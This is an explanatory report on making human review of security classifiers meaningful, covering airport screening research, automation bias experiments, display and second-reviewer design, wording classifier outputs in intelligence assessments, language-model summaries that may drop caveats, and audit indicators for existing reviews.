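Airports respond by making threats seem more common. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it are immediately told that it was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners may therefore detect fewer than 88% of real threats.

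*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inserted targets help people find the real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, the inserted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked at about as many letters as before, but looked first at those resembling the inserted targets. When every inserted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O.

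An agency should therefore insert examples of every kind of case it wants reviewers to find. If it inserts only forged passports, reviewers may get no better at noticing genuine passports used by the wrong person. To raise the share of correct flags from 0.9% to 5%, the agency would have to add about 44 true cases to the 1,009 flags, which would take reviewers another seven hours. The added cases are meant to make reviewers more alert, though this would be a drawback if the agency were trying to measure their normal performance.

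The evidence is less consistent outside Becker and colleagues' experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved. Nearly all this research involves searching images, so it may not fully apply to reviewing travel records.

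Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. They also describe experiments by David Levari and colleagues in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As clear examples became rarer, people began to include milder ones. An analyst who looks for "suspicious" travel and never learns the outcome could likewise begin to flag milder cases. Giving immediate feedback only on inserted cases seems safest, since it reminds reviewers what a true case looks like without constantly reminding them how rare one is.

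### What the reviewer sees

The screen should show the original evidence, the specific fact behind the flag and the relevant data the classifier lacked. It should describe the case without telling the reviewer what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested the effect of this difference in wording with summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and the caller's race and religion were assigned at random. A biased AI that recommended an action led participants to call the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it.

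Highlighting part of an image can distract people from the rest of it. In Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues' *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025), 112 professional airport screeners examined X-ray images with help from a simulated explosives detector, which drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. When the frame marked a harmless object in a bag that also held a knife, screeners missed more knives, even though they were certified, had practised on 66 images and knew such errors could occur. A passenger-screening display that highlights one odd booking could distract a reviewer from a more important fact further down the page.

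### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The agency can make reviewers think about a case before they see the classifier's output. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

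| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first reduced over-reliance by 0.36 standard deviations and increased correct answers on the AI's mistakes by 0.66. Participants still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI, and their accuracy across all meals hardly changed. This suggests that they also rejected more good advice, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the table implies that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. If the gains and losses stayed the same, thinking first would help only when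 the classifier was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Many security classifiers easily exceed that rate, because most of their flags are wrong.

The method's drawbacks were fairly small. A 30-second wait would add about eight hours to the review of 1,009 flags. Participants rated the designs that made them think first as slightly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not trust or like them significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that the most effective methods often strike users as frustrating or cumbersome. Still, user satisfaction is a poor way to choose a design, because in *To Trust or to Think*, people who liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

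Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. That task is closer to predicting terrorism than choosing ingredients is. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies have found that making people think first worsens automation bias.

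Experts who give their own answer before seeing the machine's can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. A ten-point difference in their own first estimate changed the final one by 5.5 points, and a ten-point difference in the AI's changed it by 4.4. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate, and moved more under time pressure.

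Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's verdict is harder to arrange for flags than for photographs. A reviewer whose queue contains only flagged travellers already knows what the classifier decided. The agency could mix in unflagged cases, but an equal number would double the work. It takes less work to hide the score and the explanation until the reviewer has recorded what the file shows. For face matching, the officer can compare the two photographs before seeing any verdict. This leaves a record of what the officer thought without the machine, which makes later audits much easier.

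### Showing uncertainty

Showing people the AI's confidence seems to do little by itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, one group saw the AI's explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, a message such as "The AI is 60% confident". Their performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the explanation. Wording may matter more. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments on medical decisions. The first presented the same error rate either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error, and emphasising the risk of error did more to reduce the AI's influence.

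The display could therefore read "of the last 1,009 flags of this type, 1,000 were wrong", which is clearer than a score of 0.92. But a reviewer who sees that line all day may start clearing everything. The display should also show the fact that would distinguish a right flag from a wrong one, such as whether the passport number matches the stolen document. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) found that screeners' willingness to act on an alarm depended on how likely alarms were to be right. It recommends giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of the bags that set off an alarm contain explosives. For border officers, an instruction might be to check three named records before clearing a flag, however unlikely it looks.

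### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Many systems let a reviewer accept a flag with one click but require a written justification for rejecting it. This encourages the reluctance to override that Sterz and colleagues warn about. The agency can remove this pressure by requiring the same short entry for either decision, such as "birth date differs" or "passport number matches stolen document".

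None of the experiments above tested equal reasons directly, so the argument for them rests mainly on incentives. Writing them also takes time. If each entry takes 30 seconds, the 1,009 flags need another eight hours, and reviewers under pressure will paste in the same phrase, such as "consistent with risk profile", which only repeats the flag. Asking for a fact that someone else can look up makes this easier to notice.

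### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer adds little work if they see only the cases that the first would act on. In the example there are 58 of these, so reviewing each for another ten minutes takes about ten hours in total. If both reviewers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, two or three wrong flags remain along with seven right ones, and precision rises from 14% to about 74%.

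It is hard to make the second review independent of the first. If the second reviewer copies the first in half the cases and judges properly in the rest, about 26 wrong flags remain and precision is only 23%. Hiding the first decision prevents copying, but two people can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same blurred photograph or incorrect record. A second reviewer with a different source of evidence, such as a call to the country that issued the passport, is much more useful than one who looks at the same screen.

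Requiring two people to agree also loses more true cases. If the agency is more worried about misses, the second reviewer has to examine the cases the first cleared. Reviewing those 951 cases takes about 158 hours, recovers less than one sought person on average and passes on another 48 innocent people. Becker and colleagues note that studies have produced conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. Checking a random 5% of clearances takes about eight hours and is better for detecting careless review than for finding a particular missed person.

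A second reviewer is most justified before an action that is hard to undo, such as an arrest or a refusal to let someone board. EU law already requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications, with exceptions.

### Who can stop an action

Reviewers can't prevent a wrong action if it goes ahead before they decide, so the agency has to settle what happens when nobody answers in time. It may be reasonable to search luggage unless the reviewer objects, but an arrest should wait until a named person confirms it. An officer at the scene should also be able to halt the arrest without a supervisor's permission.

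Air defence shows how much these defaults matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. In both systems, operators can identify radar tracks themselves or let the software do it. The software can choose targets and leave a person to fire, or it can fire by itself unless someone stops it.

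The Army preferred Patriot's faster automatic mode and made it the default in its 2002 guidance. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Crews also had reason to trust Patriot because it had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and the person who had to approve the engagement accepted a wrong identification. Requiring human approval had not made the crews independent of the machine. A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

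The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even when the software could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, reported a climbing Iranian airliner as a descending military aircraft, and the ship shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

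Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can create a bias towards the system or towards the human. The cases fit this well, but a handful of accidents can't establish how much doctrine contributed. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. It does show that a doctrine can favour human decisions and still push them towards firing, because it told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the right response did not come.

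A crowded display can also undermine a reviewer's authority. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots received so many alerts that they failed to recognise a stall. A border officer with full authority to stop an arrest may still miss the one warning that the photograph belongs to someone else if it appears among 40 equally prominent alerts.

### Training, and the cost of a wrong override

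Telling people about automation bias is probably not enough, since the screeners in Huegli and colleagues' experiment had received a briefing and still missed knives. Letting trainees experience the machine's mistakes looks more promising. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people and a simulated process-control system, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some trainees to rare failures of an automated adviser. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not reliably stop them from following wrong advice. Border officers could practise on past cases where the classifier was wrong, and on cases where it was right but an officer overruled it.

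Training will achieve little if officers are afraid to use it. Of the 951 flags that reviewers clear in the example, about one concerns a sought person, so any particular clearance has about a 0.1% chance of being a mistake. But that mistake may lead to a disaster for which the officer is blamed. If passing on an innocent traveller has no consequences for the officer, the officer's safest policy is to pass on everyone who is flagged. Precision then falls back to 0.9%, and the review only adds delay.

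An agency can protect officers who examined the required evidence and gave a checkable reason, even if their decision turns out to be wrong. It shouldn't protect an officer who never opened the file. After an incident, a colleague who doesn't know the outcome should judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the file contained at the time, ideally with the file mixed in among several similar ones. The agency should examine some wrong approvals just as closely.

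Airport screening offers a partial model for judging reviewers. At many airports, EU rules set a minimum detection rate for artificial threats, and screeners who fall below it must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. This judges them on many cases instead of one unlucky miss. But a detection rate counts only misses, so a screener could improve it by stopping more bags, including harmless ones. Reviewers of flags need a standard that covers both misses and false alarms.

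### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green doubts that design changes of this kind can make most oversight policies work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the job these policies give them, so the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

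The second flaw is more serious because an oversight rule can be worse than no rule. It can help an agency adopt a system that it couldn't otherwise have justified. It can also shift blame for the system's mistakes from the officials who bought it and the vendor who built it to the officer who failed to catch them. The exemptions in the DHS inventory for tools that only support a human decision fit this pattern.

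Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A security agency can't publish every detail, but it could give the evidence to a cleared inspector and publish the trial's error rates.

People sometimes do improve on an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive risk scores. Judges often override the recommendations, and one study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to use useful facts that the score lacked, such as violent charges. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though the address predicted little. This supports choosing and training reviewers carefully, but it doesn't support assuming that any official with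 discretion will help.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) agrees that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. She is more optimistic about what organisations can do, because militaries have unusual control over their users' training, procedures and testing. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist isn't enough to determine whether oversight works, though they warn that such experiments are expensive and their results may not apply in other settings.

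Recent evidence partly supports both sides. Thinking-first methods failed in psychiatric risk decisions and screeners missed knives, which supports Green's argument. But German staff rejected most of the automated passenger matches in 2025, so they weren't approving them blindly, although this doesn't prove that they rejected the right ones. The difference is probably that reviewers can use a police record to check an identity but not a prediction of violence. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against risk prediction than against identity matching.

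### When not to add a reviewer, and when not to use the system

A field trial should compare the classifier alone, reviewers alone and the two together. If reviewers make the classifier's decisions worse and the response to a flag is mild, the agency can drop the review. Huegli and colleagues suggest that airports consider sending every bag with an explosives alarm straight to a second inspection, instead of asking a screener to judge the alarm on screen. Another officer then tests or opens the bag, which delays the passenger by a few minutes. Kahn gives an example from aircraft carriers, where F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

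Removing the reviewer doesn't fix a weak review when the action is serious. Suppose an agency requires at least half the people it detains after a flag to have been flagged correctly. In the million-traveller example, the review must multiply the odds that a flag is correct by 111, for example by upholding 90% of correct flags and only 0.8% of wrong ones. If a trial shows that reviewers multiply the odds by only 18, the agency needs new evidence about each traveller, which it won't get by sending the same file to another official.

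Sometimes that evidence doesn't exist, as with predictions of a future attack, and more time or a better display won't supply it. A reviewer also can't correct a classifier trained on unreliable suspicions if the case file repeats them. In either case, the agency should not use the system to detain people, refuse them entry or place them under surveillance. Nor should it do so if the action happens before anyone can stop it, or if it can't pay for the hours of review that its own trial showed were needed.

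## Reporting a classifier's output in an intelligence assessment

In intelligence work, the person who checks a classifier's output rarely decides what to do about it. A technical team runs the system, an analyst combines its output with other evidence in a written assessment, and a minister or commander reads the assessment or a summary of it. The team and the analyst each pass on less detail than they have, so the minister or commander may know the least about how often the system is wrong.

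### How caveats get lost

Suppose an agency intercepts a phone call and wants to know whether a particular man, the subject, made it. A voice-matching system compares the call with a recording of him and returns a score of 0.92, which is above its threshold. The technical team has tested the system on 200 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 200 pairs from different speakers. It matched 80% of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched 10% of the different-speaker pairs, none of which came from relatives.

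The analyst's screen shows only the word "match" and the score, so the analyst writes that "the system identified the subject with 92% confidence". The summary for the minister says that the subject made the call. Nobody has lied, but the analyst never saw the error rates, and the minister doesn't learn that the claim rests on a classifier's output.

Intelligence assessments left out caveats long before machine learning. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites the Butler Review of 2004, which examined British intelligence on Iraqi weapons and found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the evidence behind them.

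Some simplification is unavoidable, because ministers have little time and many have no statistical training. Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying in steps. The analyst receives the full error rates and details of the training data, reduces them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combines those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating then helps determine the wording of the assessment.

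This would make reports more uniform, but accuracy is a poor measure to record. The classifier in the million-traveller example is 99.9% accurate, yet 99% of its flags are wrong. If it performed equally well every year, it would score highly for both accuracy and consistency. It would be better to record the share of similar past outputs that proved correct and the number of cases used to calculate it.

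### What senior officials wanted to know

Hughes and colleagues work at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned their study, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff, and ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election using outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

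The officials scrutinised these outputs much more closely than other intelligence. A minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the models and how the system had been used before. Everyone was uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They thought an AI output could justify an investigation but not, by itself, high-stakes action.

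The participants' technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew more led the discussion. One admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel comfortable making any decision.

The exercise is useful evidence of what officials ask for, but it can't show what helps them decide well. The 16 people talked together, so their views were not independent, and the researchers acknowledge that being observed may have changed how participants behaved. The exercise also didn't compare decisions made with and without the extra information, which matters because an official might feel reassured by corroboration that adds nothing.

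Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets British analytic standards, should issue guidance on how to word AI-related uncertainty and when to mention that analysts used AI.
- Assessments should be readable by non-specialists, with technical details available on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
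- Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic training on AI and how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings.
- A formal programme should accredit AI systems against minimum standards, while each organisation checks that a system suits its particular use.

The recommendation on expert briefings comes with a questionable prediction that the briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI. Familiarity can make people worry less about a system without making it more accurate. A better reason to drop the briefings would be a record of tested performance that officials already understand.

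### What agencies have adopted since

British adoption is hard to judge from outside. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) does not mention AI, and neither do the common standards PHIA (2025) published the same day, though PHIA may have issued separate guidance within government.

More information is public in the United States. In December 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, signed a standard for citing open-source material. Federal News Network reports that the standard covers AI-powered services. According to MeriTalk, it also limits the sharing of unevaluated data and explains how to assess a source's credibility.

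A broader directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies may withhold this notice for security reasons. Staff must also be able to challenge and reject AI findings. ODNI wrote the directive partly to carry out a Biden administration memorandum. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026 revoked some of his predecessor's restrictions. Parts of the directive may therefore change.

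The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label also shows whether software interpreted the image or handled its distribution, which gives a commander more information than a generic warning would. But the agency hasn't released the label's full text, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes an error rate, which readers need to judge how far to trust the product.

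### Why 92% doesn't mean "very likely" or "high confidence"

US and British analysts must choose from fixed terms when they state how likely something is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) sets the US terms, and PHIA's Probability Yardstick sets the British ones.

| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
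| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

An analyst who looks up 92% will find "very likely" on the US scale and a gap between two terms on the British one. But these terms describe the probability that a judgement is true, and a score of 0.92 gives that probability only if the system is calibrated for cases like this one. Suppose ten people use the phone and nothing else points to any of them. Before the voice match, the chance that the subject made the call is 10%. Using the tested error rates, a match raises it to

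(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

That is a "roughly even chance" in US terms and a "realistic possibility" in British ones.

The word "confidence" is another problem, because "92% confidence" usually means a score to an engineer, while intelligence analysts use confidence to describe how sound the basis for a judgement is. PHIA has analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. This example from National Intelligence University combines a high likelihood with low confidence: "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

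The fixed terms also work badly for rare events. In the million-traveller example, a flag raises the chance that someone is sought from 0.001% to 0.9%, yet both are a "remote chance" on the yardstick. PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and numbers would make them look too precise. Testing a classifier does produce such data, so a report of its output should include the numerical probability.

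Both countries' standards also require analysts to consider alternative explanations and describe the quality of their sources. ODNI's *ICD 206* requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a particular source. A useful note for a classifier would give the model's version, threshold, test data and error rates for similar cases. Analysts already describe informants' access, motives and past reliability in a similar way.

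### When two sources are really one

The officials in the Turing Institute exercise trusted AI outputs more when other evidence supported them. This extra trust is sensible only if the other evidence could have shown that the output was wrong. False corroboration occurs when two sources that seem separate agree because they share data or one depends on the other.

Suppose a second voice-matching system with the same error rates also says that the subject made the call. How much it adds depends on how often it simply repeats the first system's answer:

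| Relationship between the systems | Chance that the subject made the call | US term |
|---|---|---|
| Only one system | 47% | Roughly even chance |
| Second system always repeats the first | 47% | Roughly even chance |
| Second system repeats the first half the time | 59% | Likely |
| Second system makes independent errors | 88% | Very likely |

An analyst who sees two matches and assumes they are independent will report "very likely" in all three two-system cases. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing several models' outputs to build trust. That helps much less if the vendors trained their models on the same recordings, or if the same bad phone line causes errors in both.

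Dependence is even harder to notice when one model's output feeds another. A voice match might put the subject's name in a database. A second program, which looks for links between suspects, then finds the name and raises his risk score. The analyst now has a voice match and a high risk score that both come from one phone call. Hughes and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what data an agency collects. The new data contain the same bias, so the model assigns higher confidence to its predictions.

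People can create false corroboration too. If police watch the subject because of the match, they may see him meet someone with a criminal record. The meeting may add little, because watching the other nine phone users might have revealed similar meetings. To judge how much it adds, the analyst needs to know how often equally close surveillance of an innocent user would find something comparable.

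The best way to check that evidence is independent of the classifier is to trace each piece back to the original recording, document or witness and ask whether it would exist if the classifier had given the opposite answer. ODNI requires agencies to keep data traceable through AI inputs and outputs as far as practicable. If analysts cannot trace the evidence, they should treat sources that may share an origin as one source and say so.

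### Rewriting the claim

Suppose an informant who didn't know about the voice match also reported that the subject had the phone that evening. The analyst estimates that the informant would say this 50% of the time if the subject made the call and 10% of the time if someone else did. The informant's report therefore multiplies the odds by five, raising the probability from 47% to 82%.

One of the other phone users is the subject's brother, and the test included no relatives. If the technical team guesses that the system would wrongly match the brother's voice half the time, the probability falls to 75%. It falls further, to 55%, if the informant would have given the same report about either brother, because the voice match and the informant could then both be wrong for the same reason. The informant knows both men well enough to tell them apart, so the analyst settles on 75%, or "likely"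 on both scales.

The original sentence was "the system identified the subject with 92% confidence". A better version is:

> The subject likely made the call. A voice-matching system linked him to it, and an informant who didn't know that result said he had the phone that evening. But in tests, the system wrongly matched different speakers 10% of the time, and the caller could be his brother, who uses the same phone.

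The analyst then states the confidence level separately:

> We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one informant and nobody has tested the system on relatives.

The revised assessment omits the score of 0.92 because it doesn't help the reader. The score belongs in a technical annex with the threshold, the number of test recordings and the calculation. A minister with only a minute could read a shorter version: "The subject likely made the call, based on a voice match and one informant. It may have been his brother." This keeps the likelihood, the evidence and the main alternative, and suggests a next step, which is to find out where the brother was.

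The numbers are less precise than they look, since the analyst guessed how often the informant would be wrong and the technical team guessed how often the brother's voice would match. Writing the guesses down still helps, because a colleague can dispute them and see how much a different guess changes the answer.

### Explanations or tested reliability

People disagree about whether analysts mainly need to know why a classifier gave an output or how often such outputs are right. The Turing Institute study supports both views. Its participants disliked models they couldn't interpret, and Hughes and colleagues recommend avoiding an opaque model where an explainable method would fully answer the question. They also mention LIME and SHAP as ways to understand a model's decisions. But their accreditation programme would rely on testing and assurance, and several officials in the exercise thought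 such a formal scheme would be useful.

For a voice match, tested reliability is more useful than an explanation of the score. Most analysts couldn't interpret a list of the sound frequencies that raised the score, and even a faithful explanation wouldn't reveal that the system wrongly matches one stranger in ten. Agencies treat human sources in much the same way. They can't inspect an informant's memory, so they consider his record and whether he was in a position to know.

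An average error rate can mislead when a case differs from those in the test. To notice the difference, the analyst has to know the test conditions, such as the quality of the recordings and whether the speakers were related. A classifier's performance can also change after the test. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models degraded over time, as new data became less like the data used to train them.

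The case for explanations is stronger when a classifier makes claims that an analyst can check. If it predicts unrest in a city because of five reports of food shortages, the analyst can read the reports and may find that all five repeat one social media post, which a test of average performance wouldn't have revealed. But classifiers often have no useful track record of predicting rare events, and a persuasive explanation can't replace one. When there isn't one, the analyst should present the output as a lead to investigate and leave it out of the evidence for a key judgement.

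### Summaries written by language models

The CIA already uses AI to sort the material behind its intelligence reports, and has begun using it to write them. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate a report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects these tools to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

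An opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that a finished assessment usually omits the alternatives the analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. It argues that AI makes it practical to record each step in a searchable log. The log would help auditors, but a busy minister is unlikely to read it. Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo* warns that digital platforms that reward speed and easily read results can gradually make it harder for analysts to keep their judgements cautious.

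A language model that edits for clarity may cut words that express doubt. It could change "the subject likely made the call" to "the subject made the call", or cut the mention of the brother because it takes up half a sentence. Human editors make such cuts too, but a model can make them in thousands of documents. If each summary has a 5% chance of dropping a particular caveat, a report summarised four times has about a 19% chance of losing it (1 − 0.95^4).

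Summaries can also narrow what analysts look for. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same body of data and miss relevant information elsewhere. They report that analysts need language models to cite their sources accurately. Accurate citations let analysts check what a summary includes, but they have to go back to the original documents to find what it left out. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, stresses the need to evaluate both how the intelligence was produced and whether the information is reliable.

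An agency can test its language model on 200 old assessments with known caveats. The model summarises each one, and a person checks whether the summary keeps the likelihood, the confidence level, the main alternative and any dependence on a single source. The same model shouldn't do this check, because a model that treats a caveat as unimportant when summarising may do so again when checking. Human editors should summarise the same documents for comparison. For key judgements, it is safer to have ordinary software copy the likelihood and confidence sentences word for word into every summary and let the language model shorten only the rest.

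## Judging whether a review already in use is real

An auditor often arrives after a review has been running for months, and has no trial data and no chance to redesign it. The agency says an officer checks every flag. The auditor has to find out whether those checks stop wrong outputs, mostly from records kept for other purposes.

### Six indicators and their innocent explanations

| Indicator | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
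|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Most decisions take seconds | One fact, such as a birth date, settles most cases | Whether officers slow down on hard cases |
| Override rate | Officers reject almost nothing | The classifier is nearly always right | A random sample of accepted flags |
| Differences between reviewers | One officer rejects 2% of flags and another 25% | They receive different kinds of case | Their decisions on the same cases |
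| Errors caught in seeded cases | Officers miss most planted errors | The planted errors are harder than real ones, or the file lacks the evidence needed | Whether experts with more time catch them |
| Recorded reasons | The same phrase appears in hundreds of entries | Many cases really are alike | Whether the stated fact is in the file |
| What follows an override | Supervisors reverse it, or the same flag returns | Supervisors have better information | Who turned out to be right |

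An auditor can calculate the maximum average time per case without any logs. If five reviewers each work six hours a day and the classifier produces 1,200 flags a day, they have an average of 90 seconds per flag. If the written procedure takes ten minutes, they can't be following it for every flag. Logs give more detail, but they record how long a file was open, including time spent on phone calls. Comparing the time spent on easy and hard cases is more informative. A reviewer who takes 15 seconds when the birth dates differ and four minutes when they match is probably reading the file, while one who takes 20 seconds on every case probably isn't.

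Differences in how often reviewers reject flags mean little unless a computer assigns the cases at random. If it does, and the average officer rejects 10% of flags, an officer with 200 flags will usually reject between 12 and 28. An officer who rejects 3 or 45 needs a closer look, though the one who rejects 45 may be the only officer reviewing carefully.

To check recorded reasons, the auditor can take 50 entries where an officer wrote "birth date differs" and look up the dates. If the dates match in 20 of the files, the officers were choosing a convenient phrase. The auditor can also check when the officer wrote each reason, because one written after an arrest may be a justification for it.

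Finally, the auditor should check what happened after some of the overrides. Suppose officers reject 40 flags and supervisors reverse 30 of those decisions. If later evidence supports the supervisors in 25 of the 30 cases, the officers need training. If it supports them in only five, supervisors are undoing good decisions, and officers will soon stop rejecting flags. An override also achieves very little if it clears a traveller at one airport but the same flag is still active at the next.

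All these measures become less reliable once managers turn them into targets. Reviewers who must spend two minutes on each case can leave it open without reading it, and reviewers who must override 5% of flags can reject some at random. Seeded cases are harder to game because reviewers don't know which cases are seeded, and they come closest to measuring whether the review is real.

### Why a 2% override rate can mean two opposite things

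Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 flags and reject 20. One has a good classifier and careful reviewers, while the other has a poor classifier and reviewers who reject flags without really looking at them.

| | Good classifier, careful reviewers | Poor classifier, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 980 | 600 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 18 | 8 |
| Correct flags rejected | 2 | 12 |
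| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags accepted | 2 | 392 |

The override rate depends on three things: the classifier's precision *p*, the share *c* of wrong flags that reviewers reject, and the share *r* of correct flags that they reject:

override rate = (1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *r*.

The equation sets an upper limit on *c*, although it can't determine all three unknowns. Since *r* can't be negative, *c*, the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, can't exceed the override rate divided by (1 − *p*), the share of flags that are wrong. If an auditor learns that 40% of flags are wrong and reviewers override 2% of all flags, they catch at most 2% / 40% = 5% of the wrong ones. With the same override rate in the million-traveller example, where 99.1% of flags are wrong, they would catch at most about 2%. By comparison, German passenger-data staff rejected 59% of automated matches in 2025.

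An auditor who doesn't know the precision can re-examine 50 accepted flags chosen at random. At the first agency the sample will probably contain no wrong flags, and at the second it will contain about 20. The auditor could also tell the two agencies apart by planting ten wrong flags, because the careful reviewers would catch about nine and the others probably none. Like the original review, re-examination works much better for questions of identity than for predictions.

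### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, the face-matching phone app that US immigration officers use, is hard to audit because the officer using the app also reviews its matches. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, CBP runs the matching systems, and the app shows ICE officers possible matches with biographical details. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models itself.

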